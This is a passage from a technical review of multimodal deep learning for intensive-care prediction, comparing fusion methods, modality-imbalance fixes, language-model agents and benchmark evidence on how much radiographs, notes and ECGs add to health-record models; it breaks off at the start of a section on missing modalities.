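*m*₂ = *a* × *m*₁ + *i* × *n*

Here *m*₁ is the memory after the LSTM has processed the records, and *n* is new content. The LSTM calculates *n*, *a* and *i* from the image and its previous state, with *a* and *i* between 0 and 1. The same radiograph can therefore change the memory differently in patients with different records. If there is no radiograph, the LSTM stops after the records.

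Because the image comes last, a low *a* can erase what the records contributed. The method's performance also depends heavily on training. Hayat and colleagues first trained the image encoder to recognise 14 findings in 325,188 radiographs, and the records encoder on the prediction task itself. This raised the AUROC for predicting death in patients with both modalities from 0.817 to 0.841. Leaving out 90% of the records-only stays in the final training stage raised it further, to 0.865. The total gain of 0.048 is larger than the spread among the rival fusion methods they tested, which scored from 0.818 to 0.835.

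### Cross-attention

MedFuse's fusion step receives each modality as one finished list. Cross-attention works with the parts, such as single hours of the records, pieces of text or regions of the image. In the model by Hooman and colleagues, each hour of the records produces a query, and each image region produces a key and a value. All three are lists of numbers. The model then calculates:

output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

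*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. Multiplying an hour's query by a region's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three regions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds the weighted average of the regions' values to that hour's representation. For an hour when oxygen levels were falling, the model could thus give most of the weight to the part of the image that shows fluid.

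Updating the records with the image gives a different result from updating the image with the records. Hooman and colleagues use records, text and images, which gives six directed pairs. They add the three single modalities and one combination of all three, making ten "routes" to the prediction. When they replaced the directed pairs with simple joining, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

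Cross-attention can mix irrelevant image content into the records because its attention weights must add up to 1 even when no image region is relevant. The network can learn to avoid this by producing values near zero, but learning to do so takes data. Each directed pair of modalities also has its own parameters to fit, and the mortality cohort had only 6,677 stays.

### Shared and distinct features in DrFuse

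Records and radiographs contain some of the same information. Fluid in the lungs lowers the oxygen readings in the record and whitens the radiograph, while the position of a pacemaker wire shows only on the radiograph. *DrFuse* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains two encoders per modality, one for information that both modalities share and one for information found only in that modality.

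To align the shared representations, they convert each number to a probability with the sigmoid function and penalise differences between the modalities. They then average the two probabilities and convert the result back:

*h*_shared = σ⁻¹((σ(*h*₁) + σ(*h*₂)) / 2)

DrFuse combines information shared by a patient's records and radiograph. It converts each source's value to a probability with the logistic function, averages the two probabilities, and converts the average back. For example, if the value is 2 from the records and 0 from the image, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.50. Their average is 0.69, which converts back to a shared value of 0.80. For a patient without a radiograph, DrFuse uses the shared representation from the records alone.

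A second penalty in DrFuse is meant to separate the shared and distinct representations, which are both vectors. The penalty is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, but they can still hold the same information. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) are at right angles, and both contain the number 3. DrFuse can therefore fail to separate the information even when the penalty is zero.

Finally, DrFuse weights three sets of features for each patient and disease: those found only in the records, those found only in the image, and those shared by both. During training, small extra classifiers predict each disease from each set alone. Another penalty pushes the model to give more weight to the sets whose classifiers are more accurate.

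It is uncertain how much the separation helps when both modalities are present. In patients with radiographs, Yao and colleagues report an average AUPRC over 25 conditions of 0.450 for the full model (95% interval 0.426 to 0.498), 0.446 without the alignment and separation penalties, and 0.438 without the ranking penalty. When the test included patients without radiographs, they report a significant drop from removing the alignment and separation penalties.

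### Gated fusion

Lu and Nemati mix the two representations in proportions that vary from patient to patient. The network calculates a gate *g* between 0 and 1 from the records' representation *h_e* and the image's representation *h_c*:

*g* = σ(*W*[*h_e*; *h_c*] + *b*)

*h* = (1 − *g*)*h_e* + *g h_c*

*W* is a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. With a gate of 0 the model uses only the records, and with a gate of 1 only the image. For a small example, let *h_e* = (1.0, 0.5), *h_c* = (−0.5, 2.0), *W* = (−1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5. Then:

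*W*[*h_e*; *h_c*] + *b* = −1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.4

*g* = σ(−0.4) = 0.40

*h* = 0.60 × (1.0, 0.5) + 0.40 × (−0.5, 2.0) = (0.4, 1.1)

If the final layer has weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a constant of −2.0, the log-odds are 0.4 + 0.55 − 2.0 = −1.05, which is a probability of 26%. The probability would have been 32% with a gate of 0 and 18% with a gate of 1.

In an internal test, this design had an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.776 for an attention-based design. But because the weights on the image and the records add up to 1, more weight on the image always means less on the records, even when both matter for a patient. If each representation alone would give a risk of 60%, any mixture of the two also gives 60%, although two independent signs of risk should usually raise the estimate further. Training can compensate only by making the encoders' outputs stronger than the evidence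 justifies.

A gate can also settle near 0 for almost every patient. The image encoder then gets very little training signal and stays poor, which makes the low gate appear justified.

### Modality imbalance

The same problem can arise without a gate, because joint training corrects both encoders using the error of the combined prediction. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of death by adding a term from the records encoder to a term from the image encoder. For a patient who died, the correction to each term is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of death. If *p* starts at 0.5 and the records encoder raises it to 0.9, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The image encoder then receives a fifth of the original correction, even if it has learned nothing.

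Models usually learn faster from records than from images because two days of measurements contain more information about most outcomes than one image does. Most stays in CareBench's full cohort also have no radiograph, so the image encoder learns nothing from them.

Yao and colleagues compared models on conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical signalling. A radiograph often shows the pacemaker that treats them. A ResNet given only the image had an AUPRC of 0.625, and a transformer given only the records had 0.237. A version of MedFuse that used the same two types of encoder and received both inputs scored 0.231, no better than the transformer with the records alone.

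Longer joint training may do little to improve the encoder for a weaker modality. In *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied video clips of actors expressing emotions, where sound is the stronger modality. The video encoder's accuracy was 35.1% after joint training, and doubling the training time raised it only to 35.4%.

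Their method, InfoReg, slows the stronger modality early in training. After each pass through the data, it measures the average squared size of the corrections to each encoder, an estimate of how fast the encoder is taking in information. If this measure is still growing quickly and the modality is ahead of the others, InfoReg adds a penalty to the training loss:

(α / 2) × ‖*w* − *w*_prev‖²

Here *w* is the encoder's current weights and *w*_prev is its weights after the previous pass, so the penalty discourages large changes. The penalty's strength, α, increases with the modality's lead. InfoReg raised the video encoder's accuracy to 49.7% and the combined accuracy from 66.6% to 71.9%, without making the sound encoder worse. Huang and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, giving each encoder its own training loss in addition to the joint one, and combined accuracy was 70.8%. Adding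 InfoReg to that method raised it to 75.7%.

*Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion* (Jiang, Huang and Yang, 2025) presents AUG, a method that strengthens the weaker modality. At regular intervals, AUG compares the average probability that each modality gives to the correct answer. If one modality's average is lower, AUG adds another small classifier on top of that modality's encoder and trains it on what the earlier classifiers missed. If they gave the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the new classifier's target for that answer is 1 − 0.3λ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. AUG also trains the old and new classifiers together on the original labels, so the encoder beneath them keeps improving. The paper's pseudocode contradicts its text by adding the classifier to the stronger modality, so reimplementations should follow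 the text.

Both methods assume that the weaker modality contains useful information the model has not yet learned. If a radiograph contains little information about an outcome, AUG's extra classifiers may fit noise, and InfoReg may hold back the useful modality without benefit. It can be hard to tell whether a modality is uninformative or underused. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) could not fully separate the effect of having few radiographs from that of a weak link between radiographs and death. It also found that a better-pretrained encoder improved results with the same fusion method, and suggests that choosing the encoder may be worth more effort than refining the fusion.

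In CareBench, InfoReg and AUG had the best average ranks over the 25 conditions. Yin and colleagues conclude that correcting the imbalance matters more than using a sophisticated architecture. That is plausible, but some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tuned method-specific settings for these two and six other methods, while the simple fusion model had none to tune. A more direct test would compare the image encoder from a jointly trained model with one trained on images alone.

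### Language models as predictors

A general-purpose language model can take all the data as text, with no separate fusion step. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) fine-tunes such models to make predictions from measurements and notes in MIMIC-III. One of them, ModernBERT, predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a conventional fusion model. With the measurements alone, ModernBERT scored 0.89 and an LSTM scored 0.87, so much of the lead came from better use of the measurements. Adding the notes raised the AUROC by 0.04 for ModernBERT and 0.03 for the conventional design.

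AgentRx tests models that were not trained on the task. Al Jorf and Shamout used four open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave the models a patient summary, measurements, radiology reports and a radiograph, where available. They wrote each measurement as a time, a name and a value. If a stay had more than 500 time steps, they kept the first 100 and the last 400. The models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and whether the stay would last more than seven days.

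In some set-ups, a single agent (a language model with instructions for the task) received all the data. In others, specialist agents each received one modality, then voted or debated. The table compares several of these set-ups with MedPatch, a fusion model trained on these tasks. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

| System | Death: AUROC | Death: ECE | Long stay: AUROC | Long stay: ECE |
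|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPatch | 0.877 | 0.019 | 0.844 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, one agent | 0.756 | 0.023 | 0.714 | 0.411 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, one agent, two worked examples | 0.763 | 0.167 | 0.703 | 0.514 |
| LLaVA-Med, one agent | 0.741 | 0.835 | 0.613 | 0.803 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, specialists voting | 0.748 | 0.111 | 0.710 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, specialists debating | 0.631 | 0.091 | 0.644 | 0.121 |

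MedPatch ranked patients far better than any agent. Some agents also gave unusable probabilities. LLaVA-Med's predicted risks of death differed from the observed rates by more than 80 percentage points on average (an error of 0.835).

The radiographs improved predictions of death very little. With only the patient summary, a single Qwen agent had an AUROC of 0.667. Adding the radiograph raised this to 0.671, adding the reports to 0.732 and adding the measurements to 0.756. The radiographs helped less than the reports partly because far fewer of the test stays had a radiograph than a report.

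Debate between agents failed for different reasons in different models. The Qwen agents agreed in the first round for every patient, so they never debated. The LLaVA-Med agents never reached agreement for 53% of patients. A specialist agent also cannot use the other modalities to interpret its own. The best multi-agent design, with an AUROC of 0.762, avoided this problem by giving a final agent the other modalities along with a summary of the measurements.

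These results do not show what the leading models of late 2026 can do, because the four models tested are far weaker and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. In addition, MedPatch was trained on 17,773 stays, while the agents received at most two examples.

Such predictions can be sensitive to the prompt. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each would die within 90 days. The test used only text and was not about intensive care. For the 8-billion-parameter model, rewording the prompt changed the average AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858. Adding five similar patients with known outcomes lowered the average AUROC by 0.034, and adding five random patients lowered it by 0.043.

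The examples still raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, because the model predicted death for 18% of patients instead of 36%, closer to the 16% who died. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 84% accurate. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing chosen examples with random ones, keeping the wording the same and using measures that do not depend on a threshold.

### Attention and gate weights as explanations

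Fusion weights describe one step of a model's calculation exactly, but they do not show how much a modality changed the result. Some researchers still present them as a way to see which modality drove a prediction. For example, Rasekh, Heidari and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Precision Healthcare* that attention makes their model more interpretable and adaptable.

A gate's value does not directly measure how much a model relies on a modality. In the worked example, the gate gave the image a weight of 0.40, but the image contributed 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the log-odds and the records contributed 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75, so the image's share was 21%. Including the image also lowered the log-odds by 0.30 compared with a gate of 0. Attention weights have the same problem, because a region with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its values are close to zero. Lu and Nemati do not report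 their gate's values, so their results do not show for which patients the model relied on the image.

DrFuse's weights partly show how well each representation predicts a disease by itself, because training pushes them to follow the accuracy of the three extra classifiers. A radiograph could therefore have a high weight for pneumonia even if it doesn't improve on a prediction made from the records alone.

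Removing a modality and seeing how the predictions change is a better test of its importance than looking at the weights a model assigns. Hooman and colleagues did both. The largest weights were on the route that combines all three modalities, which doesn't show which one mattered. Removing the text lowered the F1 score for acute cerebrovascular disease, which is mainly stroke, from 0.61 to 0.12, while removing the radiograph lowered it only to 0.60. They suspect that the model relies on a shortcut. They had excluded discharge summaries, so the text was probably radiology reports, and a head scan report that names the stroke would explain the result.

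Removing a modality can also give misleading results, because the model then receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. In the same study, the AUROC for death was 0.76 with records alone but 0.70 with records and images, even though the images added information. Researchers can reduce this problem by swapping radiographs between patients and recording how much each prediction changes. If the predictions barely change while the gate averages 0.4, the gate does not measure the image's influence.

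## How much multimodal models gain over single-modality models

### The published average

Most published comparisons favour multimodal models. Of the 86 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 73 compared a multimodal model with a single-modality baseline, a model given only one kind of data. The multimodal model did better in 69 of them and worse in one, and three had mixed results. For the 61 studies that reported an AUROC, the reviewers calculated:

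relative gain = 100 × (multimodal AUROC − single-modality AUROC) / single-modality AUROC

The mean gain was 4.4% (95% interval 3.2% to 5.7%), which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.835. The interval describes uncertainty in the mean, so an individual model can easily gain much more or less.

The reviewers used each study's best single-modality model as the baseline, which is stricter than using the one the study emphasised. Other choices probably made the average gain too high. When a study tried several fusion methods, the reviewers took the one that performed best. They also excluded preprints, and a new method that fails to beat a simple baseline is less likely to appear in a journal. The 4.4% is a plain mean over studies, not a formal meta-analysis, so a lucky result from a few hundred patients can count as much as a result from 30,000. Leakage may also have inflated the average,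 because more than half of the studies used text.

When test sets are small, one model often appears better than another by chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates how likely a claimed improvement is to be false, given the size of the test set and of the improvement, and concludes that the usual sample sizes are often too small to support a claim of superiority. The median test set in the classification studies it covers had 500 images. In intensive care, a test set of 500 stays might include 60 deaths. If two models both had an AUROC of about 0.85 on that test set and their errors were highly correlated (*r* = 0.9), the difference between them would still be uncertain by about ±0.03, nearly as much as the average published gain.

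Comparing the best model from each group also favors the group with more models. Suppose 14 fusion models and two records-only models are all equally good, and researchers test them on the illustrative set of 150 deaths and 1,000 survivors. With the same correlation of 0.9, the part of each AUROC that varies independently has a standard deviation of about 0.006. On average, the highest of 14 such scores is 1.70 standard deviations above the true value, and the higher of two is 0.56 above. The best fusion model would therefore have an AUROC about 0.007 higher than the best records-only model, even though the second modality added nothing.

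*Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* added clinical notes to a health-records model and tested eight ways of condensing the notes before fusion. The AUROC for predicting death in the ICU ranged from 0.857 to 0.877 across the eight versions. The records-only model scored 0.865, and four of the eight versions beat it. Reporting only the best version would suggest that notes help.

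A weak baseline can affect the measured gain more than either of these biases. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.786 for a network that used measurements and notes. The network beat logistic regression by 0.069, the decision-tree method XGBoost by 0.037, and a neural network without the notes by 0.025. Only the last figure is an estimate of what the notes added.

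### CareBench on patients with both modalities

CareBench avoids some of these problems because Yin and colleagues ran all the models themselves on the same patients, with the same data preparation. On the matched cohort of 7,149 stays, they compared 14 fusion models with a transformer and an LSTM that received only the records, and with a ResNet that received only the radiograph. The table gives the better of the two records-only scores, which also beat the ResNet on every measure shown. The measure for length of stay is a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

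| Task and measure | Best records-only model | Median of the 14 fusion models | Best fusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotyping, AUPRC | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.495 (InfoReg) |
| Phenotyping, AUROC | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.742 (AUG) |
| Death, AUROC | 0.821 | 0.833 | 0.851 (MedFuse) |
| Death, AUPRC | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.481 (DrFuse) |
| Length of stay, kappa | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.198 (ShaSpec) |

The best fusion model beats the single-modality model in every row, but it is a different fusion model each time. A hospital can install only one and would have to choose it before seeing the test results, so the median is closer to what it could expect from an arbitrary choice. At the median, adding radiographs improved phenotyping a little, improved the AUROC for death by about 0.01, and did not improve the other two measures. Permutation tests by Yin and colleagues are consistent with this. Gains in phenotyping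 were often statistically significant, while gains for death and length of stay were smaller and often not significant.

The cleanest comparison in the benchmark is between a transformer trained only on the records and the simplest fusion model, which joins the outputs of the same kind of transformer and a ResNet for the radiograph. Adding the radiograph raised the AUPRC for phenotyping from 0.472 to 0.489, and repeated training runs of either model differed by less than 0.001. For predicting death, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.823 and the AUPRC fell from 0.447 to 0.433, but both changes were within the variation between runs.

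Yin and colleagues tried 20 configurations of each of eight of the other fusion models but did not tune the records-only networks, which gave those fusion models an advantage. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MedFuse had the best AUROC for death without it, and UTDE, an untuned method that uses cross-attention, reached a phenotyping AUPRC of 0.492.

A more serious weakness is CareBench's record data. The final inputs include vital signs, coma scores, heart rhythm, urine output, oxygen settings and weight, but not age, sex or any laboratory result except glucose. Yin and colleagues suggest that radiographs add little to predictions of death because vital signs and laboratory results already explain most of the risk. Laboratory results can't be the reason in CareBench, because glucose is the only one the models receive.

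These omissions probably make the radiograph look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Age had more influence than any of the other 1,586 inputs in the records-only mortality model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues. A chest radiograph gives clues to a patient's age and sex, for instance in the bones and the outline of the aorta. Part of what it adds in CareBench may therefore be information that every hospital already has on file.

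### Which diseases gain from a radiograph

The averages hide large differences between conditions. For nine of the 25 phenotypes, the table again compares the AUPRC of the better of the two records-only networks with that of the best of the 14 fusion models.

| Condition | Records only | Radiograph only | Best fusion model | Gain over the better single modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.382 | 0.048 |
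| Conduction disorders | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.694 | 0.046 |
| Coronary disease | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.553 | 0.038 |
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.037 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
| COPD | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.028 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.576 | 0.010 |
| Shock | 0.575 | 0.418 | 0.578 | 0.003 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.664 | 0.587 | 0.666 | 0.002 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to where each disease's signs appear. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up in the lungs, which a radiograph shows, and it also changes the pulse, blood pressure and urine output in the patient's record. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) over-inflates the lungs, which a radiograph also shows. Sepsis and shock appear mainly as abnormal vital signs and blood tests, with only indirect signs on a radiograph. Respiratory failure also fits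 the explanation, even though it affects the lungs, because oxygen levels and breathing rates already describe it well.

Many of the conditions for which radiographs improve prediction most are chronic. Two days of vital signs contain little about a patient's history, while a radiograph may show a pacemaker or the wires left by an earlier heart operation. But a hospital already has a source for that history in the diagnoses from earlier admissions, which CareBench's models do not receive. It is an open question whether a radiograph would still help with COPD or coronary disease if the model had those diagnoses.

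The gain also depends on which single modality is the baseline. For COPD, the best fusion model beats the records-only network by 0.096 but the radiograph-only network by 0.028. Comparing fusion only with the records-only network would make the benefit of combining the two modalities look more than three times as large.

The same point applies to the average over all 25 conditions. If a hospital used no fusion and ran whichever of the three single-modality networks was best for each condition, the average AUPRC would be 0.483. That equals the median fusion model and is about halfway from the records-only transformer (0.472) to the best fusion model (0.495). It slightly overstates what the single-modality networks can do, because they are picked by their test scores. Still, about half of the best model's gain over the records-only transformer seems to come from having the right modality available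 for each disease, and the other half from combining the two modalities.

Conduction disorders alone account for about a third of the difference between the transformer and InfoReg, the best fusion model. The improvement raises the benchmark score but probably helps clinicians little, because they usually already know about a patient's pacemaker.

Some of the smaller gains in the full results may be due to chance. Testing 14 fusion models on 25 conditions makes 350 comparisons, and if radiographs added nothing, up to about 17 of them would still pass the 5% threshold for significance. The gains for heart failure and coronary disease are less likely than most to be due to chance, because nearly all the fusion models show them.

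### Reports and electrocardiograms in the first six hours

To isolate the effect of each modality, Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained five variants of one model to predict death in hospital within 30 days of ICU admission, using data available in the first six hours. The first variant received only structured records, summarised as 1,587 numbers, such as the lowest blood pressure and the count of readings. The second also received ECG summaries, the third received radiology reports, and the fourth received both. The fifth had the same inputs as the fourth, but during training the researchers randomly hid the ECGs and the reports 20% of the time so that the model would learn to predict without them.

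All five variants used the same fusion method and training procedure. A biomedical language model encoded up to eight reports per patient, cut to 256 tokens in total. The ECG input had 110 columns, 100 of them for the most common printed statements, such as "sinus rhythm". The researchers trained each variant five times with different random seeds, averaged the five predictions, and tested the average on the 9,806 test patients.

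| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC | Change in AUPRC from records only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.8969 | 0.5809 | – |
| Records and ECG | 0.8964 | 0.5778 | −0.0032 (−0.0081 to 0.0018) |
| Records and reports | 0.8971 | 0.5813 | +0.0004 (−0.0036 to 0.0044) |
| All three | 0.8969 | 0.5794 | −0.0015 (−0.0062 to 0.0035) |
| All three, with random hiding | 0.8972 | 0.5778 | −0.0031 (−0.0083 to 0.0022) |

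The AUROCs differ by less than 0.001, and every interval for the change in AUPRC includes zero. The intervals are also narrow, and the largest improvements compatible with the data are 0.0019 in AUROC and 0.0068 in AUPRC. This makes the finding much more informative than a nonsignificant result from a small sample.

Most patients had neither a report nor an ECG within six hours, so an average over all patients could hide a benefit for the rest. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the patients who had each modality. Among the 1,904 with a report, adding it changed the AUROC by +0.0009 and the AUPRC by +0.0009 (interval −0.0092 to 0.0120). Among the 2,130 with an ECG, the changes were −0.0003 and −0.0005 (−0.0179 to 0.0161). The 783 patients with both showed no reliable gain. The intervals for these smaller groups are wider, so a small benefit remains possible, but the patients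 without reports or ECGs do not explain the null result.

They also trained models to predict death within 48 hours and within seven days. Across the three time spans, one of the 12 intervals for the change in AUPRC excluded zero. It came from adding reports to the models that predicted death within 48 hours, which raised AUPRC by 0.0088 (0.0007 to 0.0174) and barely changed AUROC. One such result in 12 is unsurprising, and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers removed patients who had died by the sixth hour and retrained the models, the estimate became −0.0058 (−0.0221 to 0.0103).

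A fault in the ECG or text channel could produce the same null result. The researchers found no such fault in the ECG data, and the model did use it. Among patients with an ECG, the statement "sinus rhythm" ranked 13th of 1,827 inputs by influence on the prediction. The most likely explanation is that the ECG summary mostly repeated what was already in the records, since nurses had charted the patient's heart rate, rhythm and blood pressure in the same six hours.

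The extra modalities gave small gains when the outcome had no time limit and the inputs included the total length of stay. These gains disappeared once the researchers fixed both problems. An input that is unavailable at prediction time can therefore make a second modality look useful, even if that input comes from the structured records.

The study was limited by using reports on radiographs instead of the images, and the ECG machine's summary instead of the full waveform. Staff have also written little about a patient by six hours. The researchers therefore ran another test on MIMIC-III, where about a fifth of stays had nursing notes in the first six hours and a quarter had doctors' notes. Neither type of note changed the results materially, but the test set included only 263 deaths, too few to exclude a modest gain. The patients also came from the same Boston hospital.

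### Stronger baselines leave less to gain

Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) provide the most direct evidence on baseline strength in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*. They predicted death in hospital from a radiograph and the first 48 hours of records, using 6,215 stays that had both. They compared ordinary training of the MedFuse network with MedCertAIn, a method for flagging uncertain predictions. MedCertAIn further trains the already trained MedFuse networks, with a penalty for confident answers on deliberately corrupted data, such as records with added noise or in reverse order.

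| Inputs | AUROC, MedFuse | AUROC, MedCertAIn | AUPRC, MedFuse | AUPRC, MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph | 0.615 | 0.632 | 0.225 | 0.242 |
| Records | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.393 | 0.480 |
| Both | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.466 | 0.498 |

Adding the radiograph raised the AUROC by 0.059 (a relative gain of 7.8%) with ordinary training, but by only 0.010 (1.2%) with the better training method. The gain from adding the same image to the same patients' records can therefore be well above or well below the published average, depending on the training method. Better training without any image raised the records-only AUROC by 0.065, more than the radiograph did with either method. The records-only model with better training had a higher AUROC (0.825) than the multimodal model with ordinary training (0.819).

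One possible reason is that the image had been compensating for poor training. A network that overfits a few thousand stays may benefit from any additional signal, and training on corrupted records reduces overfitting directly. Lechuga López and colleagues also ran a second search for good settings when they trained MedCertAIn, which may account for part of the improvement. Either way, most of the 0.059 gain reflected a weakness in the baseline.

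The remaining gain of 0.010 may not be real. The paper's standard errors for these scores, 0.001 to 0.004, cover only the variation between training runs. The test set has 1,242 stays, close to the size of the illustrative test set, where sampling patients adds an uncertainty of about ±0.018.

A poor encoder can weaken a baseline as much as poor training can. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all*, combined chest CT scans with health records to predict major cardiac events and, in patients with a blood clot in the lung, death. The patients were not specifically in intensive care. For cardiac events, a model using only the scan had an AUROC of 0.742. A records-only model had 0.732 with a hand-picked list of risk factors, but 0.502, no better than guessing, with the output of a general-purpose records encoder.

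Joining the scan to that encoder's output gave 0.757, which was 0.255 higher than the records-only model and 0.015 higher than the scan-only model. Fusion could also make predictions worse. For deaths after a clot, the scan alone had an AUROC of 0.837, and simply joining it to the list of risk factors lowered this to 0.819. The best of the ten fusion models reached 0.862.

### Why the results differ

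The table lists the main comparisons for intensive care, ordered by records-only score. For CareBench, it uses the simplest fusion model, because that comparison has the fewest differences other than the input.

| Study | Added to the records | Outcome | AUROC, records only | AUROC with addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechuga López and colleagues, MedFuse | Radiograph | Death in hospital | 0.760 | 0.819 | +0.059 |
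| *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* | Notes | Deterioration | 0.760 | 0.786 | +0.025 |
| Yin and colleagues | Radiograph | Death in hospital | 0.821 | 0.823 | +0.002 |
| Lechuga López and colleagues, MedCertAIn | Radiograph | Death in hospital | 0.825 | 0.835 | +0.010 |
| *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* | Radiograph | Death in the ICU | 0.865 | 0.862 | −0.003 |
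| *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* | Notes | Death in the ICU | 0.865 | 0.875 | +0.010 |
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | Radiology reports | Death within 30 days | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

The gains are largest in the top rows of the table, where the baselines are weakest. The table alone cannot prove that baseline strength is the cause, because the cohorts and outcomes differ. But the two rows from Lechuga López and colleagues cover identical patients, and there too the gain is larger where the baseline is weaker.

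The gain also depends on the kind of input added. In one exception to the pattern, from *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, adding MIMIC-III notes to a strong model raised its AUROC for predicting death from 0.89 to 0.93. Nursing and doctors' notes can contain a clinician's view of the patient's chances or a family's decision to limit treatment, which vital signs don't show. Radiology reports and ECG summaries are narrower, covering one examination or a few seconds of heartbeat. Notes are therefore the modality most likely to improve a good records-only model, if staff filed them before the prediction time.

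The evidence on full ECG waveforms is mixed. In *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs*, adding them to health records raised the AUROC for death in the ICU from 0.865 to 0.870 but lowered the AUPRC from 0.456 to 0.426. Adding radiographs, waveforms and notes together lowered the AUROC to 0.846. These small differences are uncertain because the researchers could not repeat every experiment with several random seeds. The model estimates each patient's risk as the share of 20 simulated futures that end in death, so its predictions move in steps of 5 percentage points.

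Differences in the prediction task explain much of the remaining disagreement. Radiographs help most when the outcome is a condition that they show. The extreme case is the radiological findings task in MedMod, the benchmark by Elsharief and colleagues, where the labels describe the image itself. Death has many causes, and most of them disturb the vital signs within two days. Adding radiographs can therefore improve phenotyping without improving the prediction of death, even for the same patients and the same network, as in CareBench.

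A longer time window could increase or reduce the gain from adding a second modality. By 48 hours, more patients have had a radiograph and staff have written more notes, so a second modality has more information to add than at six hours. But the records have also grown and may already contain that information. None of these studies varied the window while keeping the patients and the model the same, so the null result at six hours can't be used to infer how much reports would add at 48.

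### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison meant to show the value of a modality should change only that modality. Both models must be tested on the same patients, and the single-modality model needs the same encoder, the same tuning and the same number of training runs. The number of runs matters because averaging their predictions can improve performance. In the study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, a single records-only network had an average AUROC of 0.891, and averaging the predictions of five raised it to 0.897. That gain of 0.006 is larger than any they obtained by adding a modality. If a paper compared five averaged fusion models with one records-only model, the gain from averaging would look like a gain from fusion.

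The records-only model should receive everything a hospital would have on file at the prediction time, including age, laboratory results, earlier diagnoses and whether staff ordered the test in question. In the variant with all three modalities, the marker for whether a patient had an ECG influenced the predictions more than any single ECG measurement did. A records-only model can use the fact that a doctor ordered a test, even without the result.

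For each outcome, researchers should report how well a model performs with each modality alone and compare the fusion model with the best of these. They should use the validation set to choose one fusion model and evaluate only that one on the test set. As a control, they can also train the fusion model on radiographs shuffled between patients. If this model still beats the records-only model, the advantage comes from the larger network or its training, because the images no longer match the patients.

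The right training set depends on the question. To measure what a radiograph adds, both models should be trained on the same stays, as they were in the study by Lechuga López and colleagues. For a hospital deciding whether to install the multimodal model, the fair comparison is with a records-only model trained on all stays, including those without an image, and tested on patients who have both modalities. In MIMIC, this gives the records-only model about four times as many training stays for predicting death. How a fusion model performs for patients without an image has to be tested separately.

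Studies should report the paired difference between the multimodal and single-modality models, with an interval that reflects the sampling of patients, and should also report the variation between training runs. Narrowing that interval to ±0.01 would require a test set with about 470 deaths, roughly three times as many as in the illustrative test set.

Researchers should also state in advance the smallest gain that would justify the extra modality. Ismukhamedova and colleagues did not, so their intervals limit how large the benefit could be but do not formally show that the models are equivalent. The threshold should reflect the resources needed to run the system. In their system, the language model that processes the reports accounts for 99% of the parameters and takes up 441 megabytes, while everything else takes up 2.9 megabytes. A hospital would also have to deliver each report to the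 model on time and protect the private information in it.

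## What happens when a modality is missing

About three-quarters of the stays in CareBench's full cohort have no matched radiograph, and a fusion model still has to make a prediction for each of them.

A missing modality is a harder problem than a missing value. If a nurse doesn't chart a temperature at 04:00, the model can reuse the last reading, and it still has the heart rate and blood pressure for that hour. If a patient has had no radiograph, the model has no earlier image to reuse, and its image encoder has no input. Researchers have mostly worked on missing values. Of the 86 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 36 described a way to fill gaps in the structured records, most often by carrying the last value forward, but only six dealt with patients who lacked an entire modality.

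### Why data are missing

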